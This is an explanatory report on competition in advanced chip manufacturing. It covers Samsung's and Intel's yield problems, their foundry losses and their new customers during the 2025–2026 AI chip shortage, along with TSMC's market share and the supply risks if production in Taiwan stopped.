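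Outside customers stayed away too. By October 2024, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which had moved their flagship chips to TSMC, had not returned to Samsung as the industry expected, reportedly because its yields were inconsistent (SamMobile, 2024). Farooqui (2025) blames heat problems as well as yield for Samsung's failure to attract other chip designers at 3nm, and puts the foundry's losses in the billions of dollars. The exact losses are unknown because Samsung does not report the foundry's results separately.

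Construction of Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, stalled through 2024 and into 2025. The factory is part of a campus with a reported cost of about $44 billion. Reports at the time blamed a lack of committed customers and poor yields on the process planned for the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. Samsung narrowed the project, and the US government cut Samsung's maximum award from $6.4 billion to $4.745 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

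Samsung's case for patience was that it had started making gate-all-around transistors early. TSMC and Intel would still have to learn how, while Samsung could apply its 3nm experience to the 2nm process on which it now concentrated. Samsung could also afford to wait, because the foundry belongs to the same division as its very profitable memory business.

### Intel's five nodes in four years

Pat Gelsinger became Intel's chief executive in 2021 and promised that year to bring out five nodes in four years: Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3, 20A and 18A. Intel 7 was a new name for an improved version of the troubled 10nm process. Intel planned to regain the lead in manufacturing by 2025 and to open its factories to other companies' designs.

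In April 2024 Intel began reporting its foundry as if it were a separate business that sells chips to Intel's product groups at market prices. The table's figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Constellation Research's *Intel Foundry had $7 billion operating loss in 2023*. For 2024, the revenue figure comes from Intel and the loss figure from Manufacturing Dive.

| Intel Foundry | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
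|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27.5 billion | $18.9 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $5.2 billion | $7 billion | $13 billion |

Nearly all of Intel Foundry's revenue came from Intel itself. Outside customers paid $953 million in 2023, about 5% of the total. Intel's shares fell by more than 7% when it published the new accounts, Fortune (2024) reported.

Gelsinger asked investors to wait for the foundry to become profitable. Intel (2024) expected the foundry's losses to peak in 2024, as it finished the five nodes, and then to shrink as production moved to its newer EUV processes. It also expected the foundry to make more of Intel's own chips and increase its sales of advanced packaging. Intel aimed for the foundry to break even in about 2027 and to be the world's second-largest by 2030. Intel put the lifetime value of its deals with outside customers at more than $15 billion.

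Public money did only a little to offset Intel's foundry losses. Late in 2024 Intel signed an agreement for up to $7.86 billion under the CHIPS Act, and it had received $2.2 billion by the end of January 2025. The full award would have covered about seven months of the foundry's losses at the 2024 rate.

In 2023 Intel planned to start production on both 20A and 18A in 2024, with a PC processor called Arrow Lake as the first 20A product. In September 2024 it dropped 20A, moved the engineers to 18A and gave most of Arrow Lake's manufacturing to outside suppliers, chiefly TSMC. Production on 18A did not begin until 2025. Gelsinger stepped down as chief executive on 1 December 2024, and Lip-Bu Tan, a former head of the design-software company Cadence, took over in March 2025.

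Potential customers were testing 18A. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Broadcom, an American chip designer, had received test wafers from Intel and concluded that the process was not ready for mass production. In March 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia and Broadcom were running further tests. Such tests cost little compared with a full product, and a company can run them without intending to place an order.

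### Why good transistors did not bring orders

A chip designer needs more from a foundry than fast transistors. The foundry has to supply a process design kit, a set of files that describes its transistors and layout rules to design software from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys. Designers also license tested circuit blocks, such as memory and connections to other chips, which suppliers have to adapt and test for each process. TSMC has enough customers to make that work worth paying for, but a foundry with few customers has to persuade suppliers to do it before more customers sign up.

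Samsung had served outside customers for years, and the main design software companies supported its 3nm process before production began, so yield was probably a bigger problem for it than design support. Intel had to build much of that support while still developing its process. Reuters reported in March 2025 that some circuit blocks for 18A would not be ready until mid-2026, so smaller designers that depended on them could not use 18A before then. PowerVia added to the work because a chip laid out to receive power from the front needs a new layout for 18A.

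Tan told analysts in July 2025 that a foundry depends on trust, according to MarketBeat's *Intel Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. A customer has to believe that its wafers will arrive on time and that most of the chips will work. Intel gave customers reason to doubt this when it missed its dates for 10nm and cancelled 20A.

Intel's potential foundry customers also had to trust a competitor with their designs. In its annual report for 2025, Intel lists AMD, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Broadcom, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its product divisions' competitors. Those are most of the companies that could give it a large order for AI chips. Intel announced in 2024 that it would make the foundry an independent subsidiary, which might ease customers' worries, but Intel would still own it.

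Yield and volume depend on each other. Engineers find the causes of defects by examining finished wafers, so a foundry that makes more wafers usually improves its yield faster. Better yields make each working chip cheaper, which brings in more orders. If Samsung's yield were 50% and TSMC's 90%, Samsung would have to sell a wafer for 44% less than TSMC to match its price per working chip. That discount would leave Samsung less money to develop its next process.

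A company that designs its own chips can break out of this circle by being its own first customer. Samsung lost much of that benefit when its phone division turned to Qualcomm. A mining chip without SRAM could not replace the lost orders, because engineers would learn little from it about making the memory that phone and AI processors need. Intel was better placed because it sells enough PC processors to fill a large part of a factory. In *Steps in the Right Direction*, a letter to employees on 24 July 2025, Tan (2025) said that producing Intel's own chips in volume on 18A, starting with Panther Lake, would put the company in a better position to attract outside customers.

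### The 14A warning

In the same letter, Tan abandoned Gelsinger's approach of building factories ahead of demand. Intel had invested "too much, too soon", he wrote. He cancelled planned factories in Germany and Poland and slowed construction in Ohio further. Intel would now invest in 14A, the process after 18A, only when customers had made firm commitments.

In its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, published the same day, Intel said it had so far failed to win any significant outside foundry customers, including any for 18A, according to CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell*. This was despite the $15 billion in lifetime deals it had announced 15 months earlier. Intel also said it might pause or end work on 14A and later processes if it could not find a significant customer for 14A and meet important development milestones, Tom's Hardware reported.

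Intel said it could earn a reasonable return on processes up to 18A from its own products alone, but that 14A required too much capital for this, according to Futurum's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue*. Intel's later annual report, however, lists 18A among the processes that need more volume than the company's own products are likely to provide.

The warning may have made 14A harder to sell. A designer commits to a process years before its chips go on sale, and Intel had now said that 14A might never exist. But Intel was also telling customers who wanted an alternative to TSMC that they might lose one by waiting. If Intel gave up on 14A, it expected to gradually move production of its own future chips to other foundries, mainly TSMC.

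## The AI chip shortage brings customers to Samsung and Intel, July 2025 to December 2026

By 2026 TSMC could not make all the advanced chips its customers wanted, and several of them turned to Samsung and Intel. Orders for AI processors kept TSMC's 5nm, 4nm and 3nm lines full in the second quarter, according to TrendForce research in 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). The shortage also affected phone chips. *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reports that designers moved their flagship phone processors to 2nm partly because 3nm was the most heavily booked process.

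TSMC benefited from the shortage. After a record third quarter, it forecast another 15% rise in revenue for the fourth, which would mean growth of about 44% over the year. It was also becoming more open about its bargaining power, according to Chen's *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026). Its customers therefore had a reason to pay for a second foundry, even one with lower yields.

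### Tesla's contract and the two versions of AI5

On 28 July 2025, four days after Intel's warning about 14A, Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla. The contract runs to 2033 and covers the AI6 processor, which Samsung will make at its factory in Taylor, Texas. It is worth about $2 billion a year, or 16% of Samsung Foundry's revenue at its mid-2026 rate. TSMC takes in $16.5 billion in less than six weeks. But the contract brought a large customer to the Taylor factory, which had stalled for lack of them.

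Samsung will also make AI5, the self-driving chip that comes before AI6. Tesla is having TSMC make it too, which shows how much work it takes to move a design between foundries.

Engineers first describe a chip's function in a hardware language, and they can take that description to any foundry. The later steps depend on the foundry's manufacturing process. Software turns the description into a network of cells from the foundry's library. Engineers then place the cells, route the wires and check that every signal arrives on time. Another foundry's cells differ in size, speed and power needs, so engineers who switch foundries have to repeat these steps. They also need new versions of the circuit blocks they license.

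Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the TSMC and Samsung versions of Tesla's AI5 chip would differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently". In April 2026 he wrote that Tesla had taped out the chip to both. According to Nam's *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (2026), a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn in July that AI5 had taped out and that Samsung would make it at Taylor on its latest 2nm process, then deleted the post. Shilov's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (2026) puts Samsung's tape-out several months after TSMC's. Musk had already shown a prototype with a Korean marking from March, so Samsung seems to have made an earlier version.

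After tape-out, each foundry still has to make its own masks and produce samples, which Tesla has to test before mass production. Tesla also has to make sure that its software runs on both versions.

Switching foundries takes engineers as well as factory space. Samsung considered outsourcing the physical design of one die for Google's next AI processor because demand for 2nm had stretched its own staff, according to Wang's *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* (2026).

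### Taylor's start-up and Samsung's 2nm yields

Samsung began mass production on its first 2nm process in 2025 and moved equipment into its factory in Taylor, Texas, in April 2026. Reports disagree about when the factory started production. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in September that it had already started. In November, *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) put trial runs in the second half of December and commercial production in 2027. The November dates are more likely to be right because they match the schedule Tom's Hardware gave in August, though Samsung may have started some of the equipment earlier. Samsung eventually wants the factory to process about 50,000 wafers a month. Tesla's AI6 chip has reportedly slipped by about six months, which would delay its volume production until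 late 2027.

Estimates of Samsung's 2nm yield are as uncertain as those for its 3nm process. Tom's Hardware put it near 55% in August 2026, too low for Samsung to profit from the process. Nam reported that the market assumed more than 60%. If the 55% is for a phone chip of about 1 cm², the simple yield formula gives less than 1% for an 8 cm² die, and the version that allows for clustered defects gives about 7%. Even with spare computing blocks, a designer of very large AI chips would have good reason to stay with TSMC.

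### Samsung's other customers

Samsung said on its July 2026 earnings call that it expected to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025 and was in talks with Broadcom, according to Chen's *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks* (2026). Broadcom matters because it helps Google and other companies turn their AI chip designs into products. In October, Newsway's *엔비디아·브로드컴 손잡고 美테일러 증설* (2026) described a strategic agreement between Samsung and Broadcom and said Samsung expected to start building a second Taylor factory in November. The agreement may not yet include chip orders, since Liang's *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (2026) still called Broadcom's 2nm orders "potential" in October.

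OpenAI has said that it is jointly producing and researching next-generation chips with Samsung, according to Hsiao's *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry that is running out* (2026). Other well-known names rest on press reports:

- **Google's AI processor.** In June 2026 The Information reported that Google was discussing having Samsung make the input/output die of a future TPU, its own AI processor. This die moves data on and off the chip. TSMC would continue to make the logic die, which does the computing, according to TechNews 科技新報's *消息指台積電持續生產 Google TPU 邏輯核心，三星 2 奈米則代工元件* (2026).
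- **Amazon's and Google's server processors.** Samsung is reportedly a candidate to make Amazon's Graviton 6 and Google's Axion 3 from 2028. These are general-purpose processors, not AI accelerators, and none of the three companies has confirmed the plan, according to Voltgrid News' *Samsung 2nm Reportedly Eyed for Graviton 6, Axion 3 Orders From 2028* (2026).
- **Anthropic.** Nam mentions reports that Anthropic could have Samsung make chips of its own.
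- **Nvidia, AMD and BYD.** Nikkei Asia listed these three, along with Google and Tesla, as companies that had placed orders with Samsung or were negotiating, according to TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026).

### Intel's new shareholders and first 18A-P customers

Intel found investors before it found customers. On 22 August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. It used $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military, all of which it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The government also received the right to buy another 5% at a fixed price if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. That discourages Intel from selling the foundry, although a sale would reassure customers who are also Intel's competitors.

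Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel. The two companies planned to develop PC and data-centre chips together, but Nvidia did not commit to having Intel make its GPUs.

Panther Lake, Intel's first product on 18A, went on sale in January 2026. Intel makes the main processor die in Arizona, while TSMC makes some of the other dies in the package. In November Lip-Bu Tan said that 18A yield was "now at 70%" without saying how he measured it, according to Rojas's *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (2026). If he meant working dies of about 1 cm², Intel would be ahead of the 55% reported for Samsung. But the same two formulas would then give yields of 6% and 15% for an 8 cm² die, which is less than a maker of very large AI chips would want.

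Outside customers have been most interested in 18A-P. In June 2026 Intel began risk production of 18A-P, making small batches to prove the process. In August Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, said it would use 18A-P to develop new chips. On 18 November Tan announced that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A, and Intel's technology chief specified that the deal was for 18A-P. Intel did not name the customer or explain how the deal differed from Socionext's, according to Stan's *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (2026). It also did not disclose the volume or a production date.

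Apple would be the most important customer for Intel to win. In June 2026 the US government, by then a large shareholder in Intel, said Apple would have Intel make advanced chips. Five months later Stan noted that neither company had confirmed a deal, although reports had linked Apple to 18A-P for future Mac chips. According to TechNews 科技新報's *Intel 想代工蘋果先進晶片？* (2026), analysts cited by Reuters estimated that such chips would take two to three years to appear, and longer to earn Intel a profit. That would put the first chips in 2028 or 2029.

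Also on 18 November, Microsoft became the first company to announce it would use EMIB, Intel's advanced packaging, for chips it designs itself. EMIB connects dies through small silicon bridges in the base of the package, so it does not need a large interposer like the one in CoWoS. 박 (2026) reports in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* that this agreement is separate from the 18A-P order. Intel can package dies from other foundries, so EMIB could ease the packaging shortage even if TSMC keeps making the dies.

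### Market shares in 2026

None of this had yet reduced TSMC's share of foundry revenue, which rose to a record in the second quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The figures below are TrendForce's, as 金融界 reported them.

| Second quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from first quarter | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $40.2 billion | 12.1% | 72.5% |
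| Samsung Foundry | $3.26 billion | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| SMIC | just over $3 billion | 20% | 5.4% |

TSMC's revenue grew by about $4.3 billion in those three months, more than Samsung Foundry's entire revenue. This increase made up 79% of the growth among the ten largest foundries. Samsung's revenue grew by about $60 million, helped by higher prices and by orders for HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of memory stacks.

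If Samsung doubled its revenue and took the entire increase from TSMC, Samsung's share would rise to 11.8% and TSMC's would fall to 66.6%. TSMC would still be more than five times as large.

The ranking counts phone processors and cheap controllers alongside GPUs, so TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably well above 72.5%, and SMIC's share is a poor measure of its Ascend output. The ranking also understates Intel's manufacturing. Intel Foundry's revenue averaged $4.4 billion a quarter in 2024, more than Samsung's in the table, but nearly all of it came from Intel itself. Revenue also lags behind orders, so Tesla's AI6 will add little to Samsung's sales before late 2027.

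### If production in Taiwan stopped

TSMC's factories in Arizona would be the most direct replacement, because they run TSMC's own processes. The first factory has made 4nm chips since late 2024. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented a wafer made there for Blackwell, then Nvidia's main AI processor.

TSMC planned for the factory to make 20,000 wafers a month when it announced it in 2020. If the factory made only Blackwell dies, and 27 on each wafer were good, it would produce 540,000 good dies a month. Each processor needs two, so that would be enough for roughly 3.2 million processors a year at most. A Blackwell processor does a little over twice as many operations per second as an H100, so this upper limit is about a third of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia's chips in 2026.

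Actual output would be much lower, at least at first. The factory also serves other customers, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, needs TSMC's 3nm process, which TSMC did not plan to start using for mass production in Arizona until the second half of 2027. Packaging is the bigger problem. TSMC has been sending Arizona's AI dies to Taiwan for CoWoS, and the American packaging company Amkor does not expect its Arizona plant to start production until 2028. Intel could package some of the dies with EMIB, but designers would have to adapt their packages to it. For the first few months, the supply of new Nvidia processors might fall almost to nothing.

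Samsung and Intel could not quickly fill the gap. Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, expected Samsung to have little spare capacity by late 2026. Most designers would also have to start the work that Tesla has already done for AI5. Google's reported plan to combine a logic die from TSMC with an input/output die from Samsung in one TPU would add capacity, but it would not protect Google, because a failure at either foundry could stop production.

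Memory would also be short. South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, and the largest of them, SK Hynix, relies on TSMC for the base dies of HBM4, its newest generation. Amazon is reportedly in talks with both SK Hynix and Samsung over memory for its next AI processor, according to Shaik's *Even Amazon is in line to buy Samsung's HBM4 chips* (2026). A chip designer that switches foundries therefore still competes for memory from the same few suppliers. Any foundry that wanted to expand would also need more EUV machines from ASML.

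### Who would control the alternatives

A shift of orders to Samsung and Intel would do little to weaken Washington's control over who gets advanced chips. US export rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American equipment, which is how Washington ended TSMC's business with Huawei in 2020. Samsung's Korean factories also use American equipment, and the factories in Texas and Arizona are on US soil. If orders move from Taiwan to Texas and Arizona, Washington will depend less on another government's cooperation. Buyers in Europe or the Gulf would be less exposed to a blockade of Taiwan, but an American export ban could still cut off their supply.

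South Korea's interests may still differ from Washington's. Nikkei Asia's list includes BYD, a Chinese carmaker. Selling it car chips may be legal, but such orders give South Korea a reason to resist tighter rules. Having more foundries also gives buyers more places to hide their identity, as Huawei did when it obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo.

### Lasting customers or TSMC's overflow

TSMC's hold could be loosening even if market shares don't show it yet, because they reflect old decisions. Tesla has committed to Samsung until 2033 and is paying for two versions of AI5. The US government has a financial interest in keeping Intel's foundry alive. New orders should also help Samsung and Intel improve their yields. Samsung has raised prices on its 5nm, 4nm and newer processes, which would be hard to do if its factories were idle.

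But most of this would also happen if Samsung and Intel were only getting work that TSMC had no room for. *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) attributes Amazon's and Google's reported interest in Samsung to TSMC's lack of capacity. Google reportedly wants to keep its logic die at TSMC, which also still makes the largest AI processors from Nvidia and AMD. If TSMC builds enough factories, or demand for AI chips falls, customers could leave Samsung again, as Nvidia and Qualcomm did in 2022.

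The overflow explanation fits the evidence better so far, because the companies with the most demanding chips have not moved them from TSMC. AI5 will be an early test, because once both versions are in production, Tesla can compare the two foundries on price and yield and shift orders to whichever does better.
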